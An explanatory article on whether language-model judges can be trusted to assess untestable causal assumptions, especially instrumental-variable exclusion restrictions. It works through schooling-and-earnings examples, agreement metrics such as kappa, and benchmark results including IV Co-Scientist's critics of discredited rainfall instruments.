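# Language models as judges of untestable scientific assumptions: how far their verdicts can be trusted

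## What data cannot test, and what an LLM judge is asked to decide

Causal inference is the part of statistics that tries to establish what causes what, often from data that did not come from an experiment. Its methods rest on assumptions, and some of these cannot be tested because the data look the same whether the assumption is true or false. Researchers have long defended such assumptions with argument and expert opinion. Since at least 2024, some have also used large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to judge them. The model is given a description of the assumption, or of a new scientific hypothesis, and outputs a verdict on its plausibility. These verdicts are hard to grade because nobody observes the correct answers.

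### Schooling, earnings and distance to college

A standard example is the effect of schooling on earnings. People with more schooling earn more on average, but schooling may not be the reason. *Bridging Methodologies* (Girard and Guyonvarch, 2023) points to motivation, which can lead a person both to stay in school longer and to do better at work. Surveys hardly measure motivation, so a simple comparison of earnings mixes its effect with that of schooling. Statisticians call an unrecorded common cause like this an unmeasured confounder.

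One way around the problem is to find an instrument, a variable that shifts the treatment (here, schooling) but is unconnected with the confounder. The economist David Card used distance to college in a 1993 study, *Using Geographic Variation in College Proximity to Estimate the Return to Schooling*. Men who grew up near a college had more schooling and higher earnings than other men. The instrument estimate is the earnings gap between the two groups divided by the schooling gap. If men near a college earn $150 a year more and have 0.2 years more schooling, the estimate is $750 for each year of schooling. Card's instrument estimates were 25 to 60 percent higher than those from ordinary regression.

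*Mining Causality* (Han, 2024) states three assumptions that the division needs to give the right answer. Relevance requires that the instrument shifts the treatment. The exclusion restriction requires that the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. If Y(d, z) is what a person would earn with schooling d and distance z, exclusion means that Y(d, z) = Y(d), so distance makes no difference once schooling is fixed. This fails if colleges attract employers who pay everyone in town more, graduates or not. Independence requires that the instrument is unrelated to the unobserved causes of the outcome, which fails if ambitious families move to college towns.

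Anyone with the data can check relevance by comparing the schooling of people who live near colleges with that of people who live far from them. The other two conditions concern what people would have earned in circumstances that never arose. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, calls exclusion the method's most critical and typically most controversial assumption.

Other research designs carry assumptions of the same kind. A researcher who compares a region that raised its school-leaving age with one that did not must assume parallel trends, meaning that the two regions would have changed alike without the reform. Trends before the reform can make this more or less believable, but nobody can observe how the reformed region would have changed without it. A researcher who has no instrument and only adjusts for recorded characteristics must assume no unmeasured confounding, meaning that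 among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it.

### Why a failure of exclusion leaves no trace

A small model shows the difficulty exactly. Let Z be 1 for a person who grew up near a college and 0 for anyone else. Let D be years of schooling and Y earnings in thousands of dollars a year, both measured from some baseline. Suppose that

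D = πZ + V

Y = βD + γZ + U

Here π is the extra schooling that a nearby college produces, β is the effect of a year of schooling on earnings, and γ is the direct effect of a nearby college on earnings. V is everything else that influences schooling, and U is everything else that influences earnings. Motivation is part of both, so U and V are correlated, which is why the researcher needs an instrument. We assume that Z is unrelated to U and V, so independence holds. Exclusion is then the claim that γ = 0.

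Putting the first equation into the second gives Y = (βπ + γ)Z + βV + U. A nearby college therefore goes with βπ + γ more earnings and π more schooling, and the instrument estimate tends to the ratio of the two:

(βπ + γ) / π = β + γ/π

The second term is the bias. Because π is in the denominator, a small direct effect produces a large bias when the instrument shifts the treatment only a little.

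Now imagine a second world in which the effect of schooling is β + γ/π, the direct effect is zero, and the unobserved part of earnings is U − (γ/π)V. Earnings in that world are

(β + γ/π)D + U − (γ/π)V = βD + (γ/π)(D − V) + U = βD + γZ + U

since D − V equals πZ. Every person has the same distance, schooling and earnings as before. Exclusion holds in the second world and fails in the first, and the two datasets are identical.

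With β = 0.5, π = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, a year of schooling is worth $500, and living near a college adds $50 directly. The estimate tends to 0.5 + 0.05/0.2 = 0.75, or $750, which is 50% too high. A person near a college with V = 1 and U = 2 has schooling of 1.2 and earnings of 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.05 + 2 = 2.65. In the second world, where a year of schooling is worth $750 and living near a college adds nothing directly, the same person has an unobserved part of 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 and earnings of 0.75 × 1.2 + 1.75 = 2.65. A larger sample would not help tell the two worlds apart, because each person has the same schooling and earnings in both.

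*Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same construction. It also introduces a test that looks for any statistical dependence between the instrument and what is left of the outcome, and proves that in linear models where independence holds, the test passes whether or not exclusion holds. The test does detect failures of independence in linear models if some of the random influences on the instrument are not normally distributed.

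*Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025) warns against testing exclusion by regressing earnings on schooling and distance together and checking whether distance still matters, because confounding distorts both coefficients. In the example, suppose that U rises by 0.3 on average for each unit of V. The coefficient on distance is then γ − 0.3π = 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01, which is close enough to zero to seem to pass the test even though exclusion is false. If the instrument were valid and the confounding the same, the coefficient would be −0.06, which looks more like a violation.

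### Partial exceptions

The result above is for linear models with one instrument. Outside them the data can sometimes refute an instrument, though never prove it valid.

When the treatment takes only a few values, exclusion and independence together imply inequalities that the data must satisfy. *Testing Exclusion and Shape Restrictions in Potential Outcomes Models* (2025) gives a general form of these inequalities. Suppose the treatment is attending college and the instrument is growing up near one. Under exclusion, no one would attend and earn a high wage if raised near a college, but attend and earn a low wage if raised far from one. So the share of the near group who attend and earn high wages, plus the share of the far group who attend and earn low wages, cannot exceed 1. Shares of 60 and 50 percent would refute the instrument. But if only 30 percent of the near group and 25 percent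 of the far group attend at all, the sum cannot exceed 55 percent, so this inequality holds however large the direct effect of living near a college is on graduates' wages.

The tests become sharper if we also assume monotonicity, meaning that the instrument never pushes anyone away from the treatment. Imbens works through an experiment in which randomly chosen doctors received a letter urging them to vaccinate patients against influenza. If the letter acts only through vaccination, the share of patients who are both vaccinated and hospitalized should be at least as high among those whose doctors received the letter as among the rest. The share was 2.11 percent with the letter (31 of 1,472 patients) and 2.16 percent without it (30 of 1,389), a slight violation that is not statistically significant. Imbens adds that no test of this kind is sure to catch every invalid instrument, even with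 an unlimited sample.

Researchers have run such tests on Card's instrument, distance to college. *A Test for Instrument Validity* (Kitagawa 2015) presents one for treatments with two values, and it rejects the instrument when the analysis ignores other characteristics of the men. *Testing Instrument Validity with Covariates* (Carr and Kitagawa 2021) adds all of Card's control variables, such as parental education and residence in a metropolitan area, and could no longer reject it. The same procedure did reject, at all conventional significance levels, an instrument based on changes in Britain's school-leaving age. These tests check several assumptions jointly, so a rejection may come from a failure of exclusion, independence or monotonicity, or from a wrong choice of functional form. An invalid instrument may also pass if the violation is of a kind the inequalities do not cover.

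Validity is even harder to test when the treatment is continuous, such as a drug dose. Gunsilius (2018), in *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables*, proved a conjecture of the computer scientist Judea Pearl that if the researcher puts no restriction on how the variables are related, a valid instrument is compatible with every possible dataset, even an infinite one. Requiring the relationships to be continuous restores some testable consequences. This is consistent with the linear example, because even when some datasets would refute a model, the particular failure that matters may produce a dataset that does not refute it.

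Researchers with several instruments for the same treatment can also compare their estimates. If the treatment affects everyone equally, valid instruments should all give the same estimate, apart from chance. The test of overidentifying restrictions is built on this idea. Masten and Poirier (2018) cite it as a well-known way to refute an instrument model and trace it to work published between 1949 and 1982. The test can miss invalid instruments when their bias terms are equal. For example, a second instrument with π = 0.4 and γ = 0.1 also gives 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Methods that pick the valid instruments out of a larger set need a further assumption, such as that more than half are valid, which the data cannot confirm either. Nor does disagreement prove that an instrument is invalid. When effects differ between people, each instrument measures the effect on those whose treatment it changes,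 so two valid instruments can give different answers.

### How researchers argue for an assumption

Han describes the justification of exclusion as largely rhetorical, and good arguments for it are quite specific. For the influenza letter, Imbens divides patients by how they respond. Some would get the vaccine with or without the letter. They are probably at higher risk, and a doctor alerted by the letter might also tell them to avoid exposure, so the letter could affect their health other than through the vaccine. Others would not get the vaccine in either case. Their doctors presumably see little risk and would do nothing else, so exclusion is believable for them. Imbens reasons the same way about the American draft lottery as an instrument for military service. Men who were fit but unwilling to serve may have stayed in education or left the country because of a bad lottery number, and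 either choice could alter their later earnings. Random assignment of the numbers does not rule this out.

To make the argument, a researcher therefore names routes from instrument to outcome that bypass the treatment, then gives reasons to think each one is closed. Sometimes data can help with a named route. *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* (Danieli, Nevo and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of how watching Fox News affects Republican voting, with the channel's position on local cable as the instrument. The worry was that cable companies gave Fox a better position in conservative places, so the researchers checked whether the position was related to the Republican vote in 1996. In a survey of highly cited economics articles that use instruments, Danieli and colleagues found that 51 percent included some such indirect test, and that the median article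 with one used 3.5 comparison variables. Each of these tests addresses a threat that somebody has thought of. The 2025 guidelines also give a rule of thumb that the less specific an instrument's effects are, the less likely exclusion is to hold. Their warning example is rainfall, which affects almost everything.

An untestable assumption differs from a hypothesis that nobody has tested yet. A laboratory can settle in a few weeks whether a compound slows the growth of a tumor cell, but no further analysis of the schooling data can settle whether distance to college affects earnings only through schooling, though the two claims may be equally uncertain today. "Untestable" here means untestable with the data a study has, and other evidence may bear on the claim. If a researcher found a group whose schooling did not respond to distance, any link between distance and earnings in that group would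 have to be a direct effect. Applying the result to everyone else would require assuming that the direct effect is the same for them, which is again untestable in the original data. The difference matters because later experiments can show whether a judge was right about a hypothesis, but they seldom can for an assumption about schooling decades ago.

### What an LLM judge is

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to score, accept or reject a claim. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as E ← P(x ⊕ C). The model P receives the item x and a context C, usually a prompt that sets out the task and the criteria, and generates an evaluation E, which is the verdict. The practice spread from chatbot evaluation, where *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed it as a cheaper substitute for human ratings.

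The judge can give its verdict as a score, such as 7 out of 10 for plausibility, or as a label, such as "valid", "doubtful" or "invalid". It can also say which of two claims is better, or accept or reject a single claim. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) makes its main distinction between judging one candidate alone and judging several side by side.

Preferences between pairs tend to shift less than scores when the underlying model changes. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so a list of 40 proposed instruments contains 780 pairs. The better of two instruments may also still be invalid. A researcher who has to decide whether to run a study needs an acceptance or a rejection, or a score with a threshold, which is equivalent.

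LLM judges of causal assumptions already exist. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) uses one set of LLM agents to propose instruments and possible confounders for a given treatment and outcome, and two more agents to give each instrument a yes or no, one on exclusion and one on independence. The independence agent checks each instrument against the confounders that the first set listed, so it can miss a confounder that isn't on the list. Han used a language model to search for instruments, surveyed economists about the results, and trained a judge on the economists' scores. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach, 2026) describes a reviewer agent that challenges assumptions in a study plan, such as parallel trends and exclusion, and approves the plan or sends it back.

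Because data cannot distinguish the two worlds, neither a language model nor a person can work out γ from the schooling dataset, even after reading all of it. A model's judgment has to draw on what its training text contained about colleges, towns and wages, and on its ability to think of routes that the researcher missed. A human expert contributes the same sort of thing. But the model may instead be repeating what the literature says about a famous instrument, and the verdict alone does not show whether it is.

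### Three things a verdict can be right about

Suppose a judge reads a paper that uses distance to college and answers "valid". There are at least three ways to mark that answer, and they can give different results.

The first is whether the assumption is true, meaning that γ is zero. The paper's readers care about this because the size of the error in the estimate depends on it, but nobody observes it.

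Expert opinion is the usual replacement. Researchers ask economists to rate the instrument and check whether the judge's rating is close to theirs. Han's judge learns from this kind of data. Close agreement would show that it can stand in for the economists, but not that the economists are right. Experts also disagree with one another. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a study in which one judge agreed with at least one expert on 83 percent of items but with the majority on only 51 percent.

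A judge can also assess whether a paper reports adequate evidence, meaning that it states the assumption, deals with the obvious alternative routes and runs the checks that are possible. Girshovitz and colleagues include this in their definition of a valid analysis, which must estimate accurately when its assumptions hold, declare those assumptions and assess the ones that the data can test. Adequacy is the easiest of the three to verify because the evidence is on the page. But a careless paper may rest on a true assumption, and a false assumption may pass every check available to a careful paper. A judge that reliably spots missing checks is therefore a useful referee, but its approval does not establish the value of γ.

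### Measuring agreement

Most evaluations report how closely a judge's verdicts match those of people. For scores the common measure is rank correlation, which asks whether two raters put the items in the same order. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Take five proposed instruments, scored from 0 to 100:

| Instrument | Experts' average | Judge |
|---|---|---|
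| A | 80 | 95 |
| B | 60 | 88 |
| C | 50 | 90 |
| D | 30 | 85 |
| E | 10 | 80 |

The orders differ only in that B and C are swapped. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here S = 2 and n = 5, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Despite this high correlation, if a score of 70 or more counts as accepted, the experts accept one instrument and the judge accepts all five. Rank correlation doesn't measure the level of the scores, which determines what is accepted. Calibration, the adjustment of a judge's scores to the experts' scale, is meant to correct this.

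For labels and accept-or-reject verdicts, the simplest measure is the percentage of items on which judge and expert agree. It flatters a judge when most items fall in one category. Suppose an expert accepts 80 of 100 claims. A judge that accepts everything, without reading, agrees with the expert 80 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

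κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the judge that accepts everything, chance agreement is also 80 percent, so kappa is 0. Suppose a second judge accepts 70 of the 80 claims that the expert accepts and 10 of the 20 that the expert rejects. It also agrees with the expert on 80 claims in 100, but its chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. This judge agrees with the expert more often than chance would predict, but it still accepts half of the claims that the expert rejects. If the expert is right, its false acceptance rate, the share of invalid claims that it accepts, is 50 percent.

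The correction is often large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. A judge with 85 percent agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. The paper attributes the gap to evenly balanced labels, which is hard to reconcile with the formula for kappa. Those two figures imply chance agreement of about 71 percent, whereas three labels used equally often would give 33 percent.

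Kappa has its own fault when nearly every item belongs to one category. If judge and expert each reject 4 claims in 100 and pick different ones, they agree on 92 percent, yet kappa is slightly below zero. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text, reports this problem in its quality ratings and explains that small changes in either kind of agreement then cause large changes in kappa. A low kappa in such a sample may reflect the mix of cases more than the judge's performance, so it helps to see the full table of acceptances and rejections.

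A kappa value is not good or bad by itself, because experts also disagree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) therefore computes kappa between every pair of its five human annotators, which gives ten values, and compares the judge's kappa with that range. For ordered scores, it uses a weighted kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The comparison is fair to the judge, but it sets a low standard where experts are divided. If two economists reach a kappa of only 0.3 on whether instruments are valid, a judge can match that level of agreement and still be wrong about many of the instruments.

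## Tests on instruments the literature has already accepted or rejected

After decades of argument, economists have more or less agreed on whether to accept or reject a few instruments. These cases can be used to grade a judge without asking a new panel of experts. A competent judge should accept the instruments that have survived criticism and reject the ones that have not. The method's weakness is that the criticism is published, so the model's training data probably includes the answers.

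*IV Co-Scientist*, the system of LLM agents mentioned earlier, includes a test of this kind. Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues built the system so that language models could stand in for experts in judging assumptions that data cannot test.

### How IV Co-Scientist proposes and vets instruments

The system works on Gapminder, a public database of more than 500 social, economic and health indicators for over 200 countries and territories. It first keeps pairs of indicators whose correlation is stronger than 0.7. One LLM agent then picks the pairs a policymaker would care about. Another judges which indicator in each pair is the cause, and the system keeps the pair only if a Granger causality test gives the same direction. This test checks whether past values of one indicator help to predict the other. Each remaining pair consists of a treatment and an outcome, such as GDP and health.

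An agent prompted to act as an economist then lists five possible instruments for each pair, and another lists five possible confounders. The exclusion critic and the independence critic, which is also given the list of confounders, check each instrument, and only those that both accept are kept. A last agent looks for a Gapminder indicator that can stand in for each remaining instrument, and an ordinary regression tests relevance.

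An invalid instrument may fail only one of the two critics' tests. Rainfall, for example, is often unrelated to the confounders, so the independence critic can correctly pass it even when it violates exclusion. Only the exclusion critic can then catch the flaw. Both prompts also end by asking for the answer in the form "Answer = [Valid]", with no matching example of a rejection, which may bias the critics toward acceptance.

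The independence critic's strictness depends on how many confounders it is given. Sheth and colleagues found that one confounder gave it too little information and that ten led it to reject plausible instruments, so they used five. Whether an instrument is independent does not depend on the length of this list, so some of the verdicts must be wrong, and we cannot tell which from the data.

### Recovering accepted instruments

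Sheth and colleagues first checked whether the system finds instruments that economists already accept. They chose five questions: the effects of military service on earnings, education on wages, housing on crime, healthcare on mortality, and migration on wages. For each question, they took an instrument from a published study and compared the system's surviving suggestions with it. They ran the test with five models: GPT-4o and o3-mini from OpenAI, QwQ from Alibaba, and small and large versions of Meta's Llama 3.1.

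| Question | GPT-4o, "exact match" | GPT-4o, "conceptual match" | Small Llama 3.1, "conceptual match" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military service and earnings | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Education and wages | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Housing and crime | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Healthcare and mortality | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Migration and wages | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The names of the two measures are misleading, because both score similarity rather than count matches. "Exact match" is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the suggested instrument and the published one, so 0.74 does not mean that the model found the instrument in 74 percent of attempts. Two phrases about the same topic can score well above zero without naming the same thing, and 0.74 is hard to interpret without a score for unrelated suggestions. "Conceptual match" is another language model's rating of how similar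 the two instruments are in causal terms, so using it as evidence that LLM judges are reliable assumes that this judge is reliable.

GPT-4o, o3-mini and QwQ all scored a perfect conceptual match on military service and education, probably the two most familiar examples in the teaching of instruments. The published source for education uses a person's quarter of birth, which its own title calls a weak instrument. The test therefore measures knowledge of which instruments economists have used, a sensible minimum for a proposer. It reveals little about the critics, because the scores combine the work of proposers and critics and so do not show how often a critic rejected an accepted instrument that a proposer had found.

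### Rejecting discredited instruments

In the next test, the models' task is closer to judging. Sheth and colleagues collected five treatment and outcome pairs for which researchers had used an instrument that others later criticized. They first asked each model to propose instruments and noted whether the discredited one appeared. Whether or not it did, they then inserted it fourth in the list, alongside five other candidates, and passed the list to the critics. This gives 25 verdicts, one for each combination of model and instrument.

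| Treatment and outcome | Discredited instrument | Models that proposed it | Models with a critic entry of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP and conflict | Rainfall | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Body mass index and blood pressure | Genetic variants | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Church attendance and crime | Rainy days | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Voter turnout and vote share | Rainfall | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Protests and consumer prices | Rainfall | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

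The proposers suggested the discredited instrument in 21 of 25 cases. It is unclear what an entry of 1 means for the critics. A downward arrow over their column marks lower values as better, so a 1 should mean that the critic accepted the flawed instrument, which gives a false acceptance rate of 9 in 25, or 36 percent. But the table's caption and a sentence in the text both define a 1 as the critic correctly identifying the invalid instrument. The critics would then have caught 9 and accepted 16, a false acceptance rate of 64 percent.

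The discussion of the results supports the lower figure. Sheth and colleagues write that the critic is "often able to detect and reject" flawed suggestions, even those of strong models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o's row contains a single 1, so under the caption's definition its critic would have missed four of the five, which does not fit that description.

Even the better figure, 36 percent, is not reassuring, and it is very imprecise. If the 25 verdicts were independent, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 20 to 55 percent. But four of the five instruments are rain, so the verdicts are not independent. The fifth instrument, which is genetic, is a doubtful entry in the answer key. The source cited for it reviews estimators for genetic studies of this kind, which researchers still carry out routinely. Whether such an instrument is valid depends on the gene variants in question,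 so a critic that accepted it was not clearly wrong.

The test doesn't measure how often a critic rejects valid instruments, because the other five candidates on each list were the model's own suggestions, whose validity nobody had established. A critic that rejected everything would therefore have got a perfect score. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones, so the percentages may be too pessimistic for current models.

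### Do the surviving instruments agree?

For new questions there is no published verdict to compare with, so Sheth and colleagues devised a consistency score. They take two instruments that survived the critics, estimate the treatment's effect with each, and measure the gap between the estimates. Then they do the same with two variables drawn at random from Gapminder. The score is the first gap divided by the second:

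C = |β̂(Z₁) − β̂(Z₂)| / |β̂(R₁) − β̂(R₂)|

Z₁ and Z₂ are the suggested instruments, R₁ and R₂ are the random variables, and β̂ is the estimated effect. A score below 1 means the suggested instruments agree more closely than the random variables. The idea is that two valid instruments should isolate the same effect, whereas estimates from two arbitrary variables will vary widely.

The scores came out near 0.5 for every model and question, with a range from 0.505 to 0.581. The five models are not five separate confirmations, because some of them proposed much the same instruments and so have identical scores. To see whether 0.5 could be luck, Sheth and colleagues compared the suggested instruments with 2,000 random pairs for each question:

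| Treatment and outcome | Score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GDP and health | 0.515 | 0.072 |
| Income and carbon emissions | 0.524 | 0.048 |
| Sanitation and child mortality | 0.508 | 0.033 |
| Poverty and cholesterol | 0.532 | 0.051 |
| Female literacy and number of children | 0.518 | 0.061 |

Only two of the five p-values fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, and none would pass a correction for having run five tests. Together they are stronger evidence. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, gives about 0.001 if the tests are independent, which is doubtful because they all use data on the same countries. So the suggested instruments probably agree better than random variables would, but it is still unclear whether this agreement is evidence that the instruments are valid.

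Two instruments can agree because they share an error. They give the same wrong estimate if they have the same bias γ/π (direct effect over effect on the treatment), which happens whenever they act through the same intermediate step. For the effect of GDP on health, GPT-4o's critics accepted distance to a port and global commodity prices, both of which plausibly act through trade. Suppose a unit of trade raises GDP by a and also improves health directly by b, perhaps by bringing in medicine. An instrument that shifts trade by c then has π = ac and γ = bc, so c cancels and the bias is b/a. If a = 2 and b = 1, every instrument that acts through trade gives an estimate that is too high by 0.5, however strongly it shifts trade. A language model that keeps returning to the same few mechanisms is likely to produce instruments that share a bias in this way.

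A formula in the appendix to *IV Co-Scientist* splits the expected squared gap between two estimates into the variance of each estimate plus the square of the difference between their biases. Sheth and colleagues infer from this that a low score implies low bias, but two large, equal biases can also produce a low score, because the formula includes only the difference between them.

Econometricians have known this about the older test of overidentifying restrictions, which also relies on agreement between instruments. Parente and Santos Silva (2012) argue in *A cautionary note on tests of overidentifying restrictions* that such tests give little information on whether the underlying economic model's assumptions are valid. *A note on the (in)consistency of the test of overidentifying restrictions* (2012) describes the violations that the test can miss however large the sample is.

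Valid instruments may also disagree when effects differ between people. A higher school-leaving age keeps girls in school who would have left early, while a scholarship may help girls who wanted to continue but could not afford it. The GPT-4o critics accepted both as instruments for estimating the effect of female literacy on family size. If literacy reduces family size by 0.5 children in the first group and 1.5 in the second, the two estimates will differ by one child even if both instruments are valid. In discussing sanitation and child mortality, Sheth and colleagues read a difference between the two suggested instruments as a sign that the effect varies between groups, and a difference between the two random variables as a sign that those variables are weak or invalid. The consistency score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

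Another problem with the comparison is that a random variable may predict the treatment poorly. The F-statistic is the usual measure of this predictive strength, and in a given sample the standard error of the estimate is roughly proportional to 1/√F. GPT-4o's instruments for GDP and health had an F of 14.28. Two random variables with a quarter of that, about 3.6, would have standard errors twice as large and gaps typically about twice as wide. The score would then be around 0.5 even if all four variables were equally valid. Many of Gapminder's indicators rise and fall with national income, so random variables won't always be weak, but the researchers don't describe matching them to the suggested instruments on strength. Matching them would rule out this explanation for the score, though the problem of shared bias would remain.

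### Recalling a critique or working one out

Sheth and colleagues also showed the accepted and rejected instruments to a university economist. The economist found the critics' reasoning generally sound but noticed that the accepted instruments were often no more valid than the rejected ones. The rejected instruments were more specific and more debated, often with known critiques.

GPT-4o's lists support this. For GDP and health, the critics rejected the death rates of early European settlers, an instrument that economists have disputed in print for years. The rejection is defensible because places that were deadly for settlers may still be unhealthy. But for the effect of income on carbon emissions, the critics accepted a country's industrial or resource endowments. A country with a lot of coal will probably burn more of it at any level of income, so exclusion clearly fails. One explanation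 is that the model's training data discussed the flaw in settler mortality, while the model had to identify the flaw in resource endowments unaided.

The same explanation could apply to rain. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon reviewed 289 studies that use weather as an instrument and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to it. Each variable is a potential violation of exclusion. For example, a study that uses rain as an instrument for income has to assume that rain affects income, and a study that uses it as an instrument for voter turnout has to assume that rain affects turnout. If both are right, rain can also affect the income study's outcome through turnout, unless turnout has no influence on that outcome. Mellon then used sensitivity analysis to show that many of these potential violations are strong enough to overturn published results.

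Data have also cast doubt on one well-known use of rainfall as an instrument. Researchers had used it since 2004 to study whether falls in income cause conflict. Heather Sarsons looked at Indian districts downstream of dams, where income depends much less on rainfall. If rainfall affected conflict only through income, it should have had less effect on conflict there, but it still predicted conflict.

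These objections could appear many times in a model's training data. *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), a blog post, discussed Mellon's paper in October 2020, when the count was 137 violations, years before any of the five tested models came out. A critic that rejects rainfall may therefore be working out that rain damages roads and keeps protesters at home, or it may be repeating that rainfall is a bad instrument. On the reading that favors the critics, they accepted rain in 6 of 20 cases and genetic variants in 3 of 5. One would expect this pattern if the critics were relying on recall, but genetic variants are the only instrument compared with rain, and their validity is questionable.

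An instrument with a similar flaw and a smaller literature would make a better test. Lightning is a candidate, since researchers have used it as an instrument for telephone coverage. The World Bank's *Are lightning strikes the new rainfall IV* applies Mellon's argument to lightning. A critic that rejected lightning before anyone had published such a post would have had to apply the argument itself. One could also keep rain as the instrument but change the setting so that a standard objection no longer applies, for example by asking about turnout in an election held entirely by mail. A critic that still raised the objection would be repeating it from memory.

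A model's recall of the literature is still useful to a researcher who has not heard of Mellon's catalogue. But recall does not help with a new instrument, which is when a researcher most needs a judge, and a model that relies on it will tend to favor instruments that nobody has criticized yet.

### Tests on less familiar cases

Researchers disputed whether language models reason about causes or recite them before anyone used the models to judge instruments. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argued that the models cannot be causal. A text corpus contains many statements of causal fact, such as that smoking causes cancer, and these statements are correlated with one another and with the questions people ask. Zečević and colleagues conjectured that a model which answers a causal question correctly has learned those correlations, and found that the models of the time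 were weak even at reciting causal facts. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) is similarly skeptical. It tested a group of models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and reports that some of the group got markedly worse at recognizing causal relations when a sentence named the effect before the cause. Letting a model accept or reject instruments would give it a larger role than the non-decisional support the title recommends.

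*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, tried to measure recitation directly. It used causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The researchers gave models such as GPT-4 the name of a well-known graph and its variables, and asked for the arrows. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 when the model finds every arrow and adds no false ones. The score was 1.00 for three small graphs from the 1990s, between 0.36 and 0.49 for three larger ones, and zero for four graphs from recent papers.

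A model can still offer something on a new graph, despite those zeros. When the researchers questioned the model step by step, it scored 0.54 on one of the recent graphs, about Alzheimer's disease, and 0.93 on a famous graph of similar size. Part of the difference may come from the answer key. The five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially, and it contains the arrows that at least two of them drew. Combining the model's graph with a statistical method raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67.

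A newer model behaves in the same way. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) asked gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to write out graphs from their names alone. The model reproduced the famous Asia graph almost perfectly. For a graph about British property investment, it produced 25 variables, but only two of them were among the 27 in the real graph.

*DMCD* (2026), on the other hand, presents evidence that a model can use the meaning of variables without remembering the source. When asked to complete distinctive sentences from the papers that introduced the test graphs, the model behind its system invented plausible but wrong endings. This doesn't rule out memory, because a model could forget a paper's wording and still remember its conclusion. But reading something once doesn't ensure that a model remembers it. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that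 models were no better at judging causal statements they had seen in training, and cites research that reliable memorization takes more than 100 repetitions. Training data may well repeat the case against rainfall as an instrument that often, but it will not do so for an obscure instrument.

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, from economics. It contains 10,490 findings, each with a description of its setting, from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. A model has to predict whether the study found a positive, negative or mixed effect, or no significant effect. The current version covers 19 models, including some from 2026.

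To check for memorization, Lee and colleagues assembled 101 cases from working papers issued after August 2025. Average accuracy was 72.17 percent, compared with 74.75 percent on the main set. The margin of error for a single model on 101 cases is about 9 points either way, and the two sets differ in composition, so the comparison can't show precisely how much memorization contributes. A large drop would still have been visible, and there was none. In a separate check on 68 papers, commercial models could name the paper, an author and the journal from the description in 22.7 percent of cases, and naming the paper was not reliably associated with a correct prediction. These results are fairly good evidence that models can predict the direction of economic effects without having read the study.

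Models do much worse when a familiar result does not carry over to a new setting. In one task, Lee and colleagues also gave the model the finding of a related study from another setting. When the two studies had found effects of different signs, average accuracy was 44.27 percent, and it rose to 55.81 percent when they removed the related study. Models varied widely on these conflicting cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 80.6 percent of them and GPT-5.2 in 47.6 percent. A model judging instruments could likewise be misled by a critique that is correct for one country or period but not for another.

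One result bears more closely on exclusion, because accepting an instrument means predicting that it has no direct effect on the outcome. When a study had found no significant effect, the models predicted this only 19.16 percent of the time. If they do the same with direct effects, an LLM judge should object too often to sound instruments. The critics in *IV Co-Scientist* do not look especially prone to this, since they accepted 12 of GPT-4o's 25 suggestions. The two results are hard to compare, though, because a study may miss an effect that exists, and journals publish few null results for models to learn from.

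*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tests whether a model can set up a whole analysis. It has 174 questions with real datasets, drawn from 73 published papers and three textbooks. The model must name the research design and fill in its parts, such as the treatment, the control variables and the instrument. GPT-5.3 named the right design in 81 percent of cases and got every part right in 37.9 percent. For the 22 questions that call for an instrument, the figures were 86.4 and 36.4 percent.

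The low figures partly reflect strict marking. In 28 of the 44 questions about designs with a cutoff, the model chose the right design but gave the estimated effect a different technical label from the answer key's. Other errors matter more. For example, one study of how having sisters affects men's attitudes to gender roles uses the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument for the share of sisters. GPT-5.3 missed the instrument and proposed adjusting for recorded characteristics instead.

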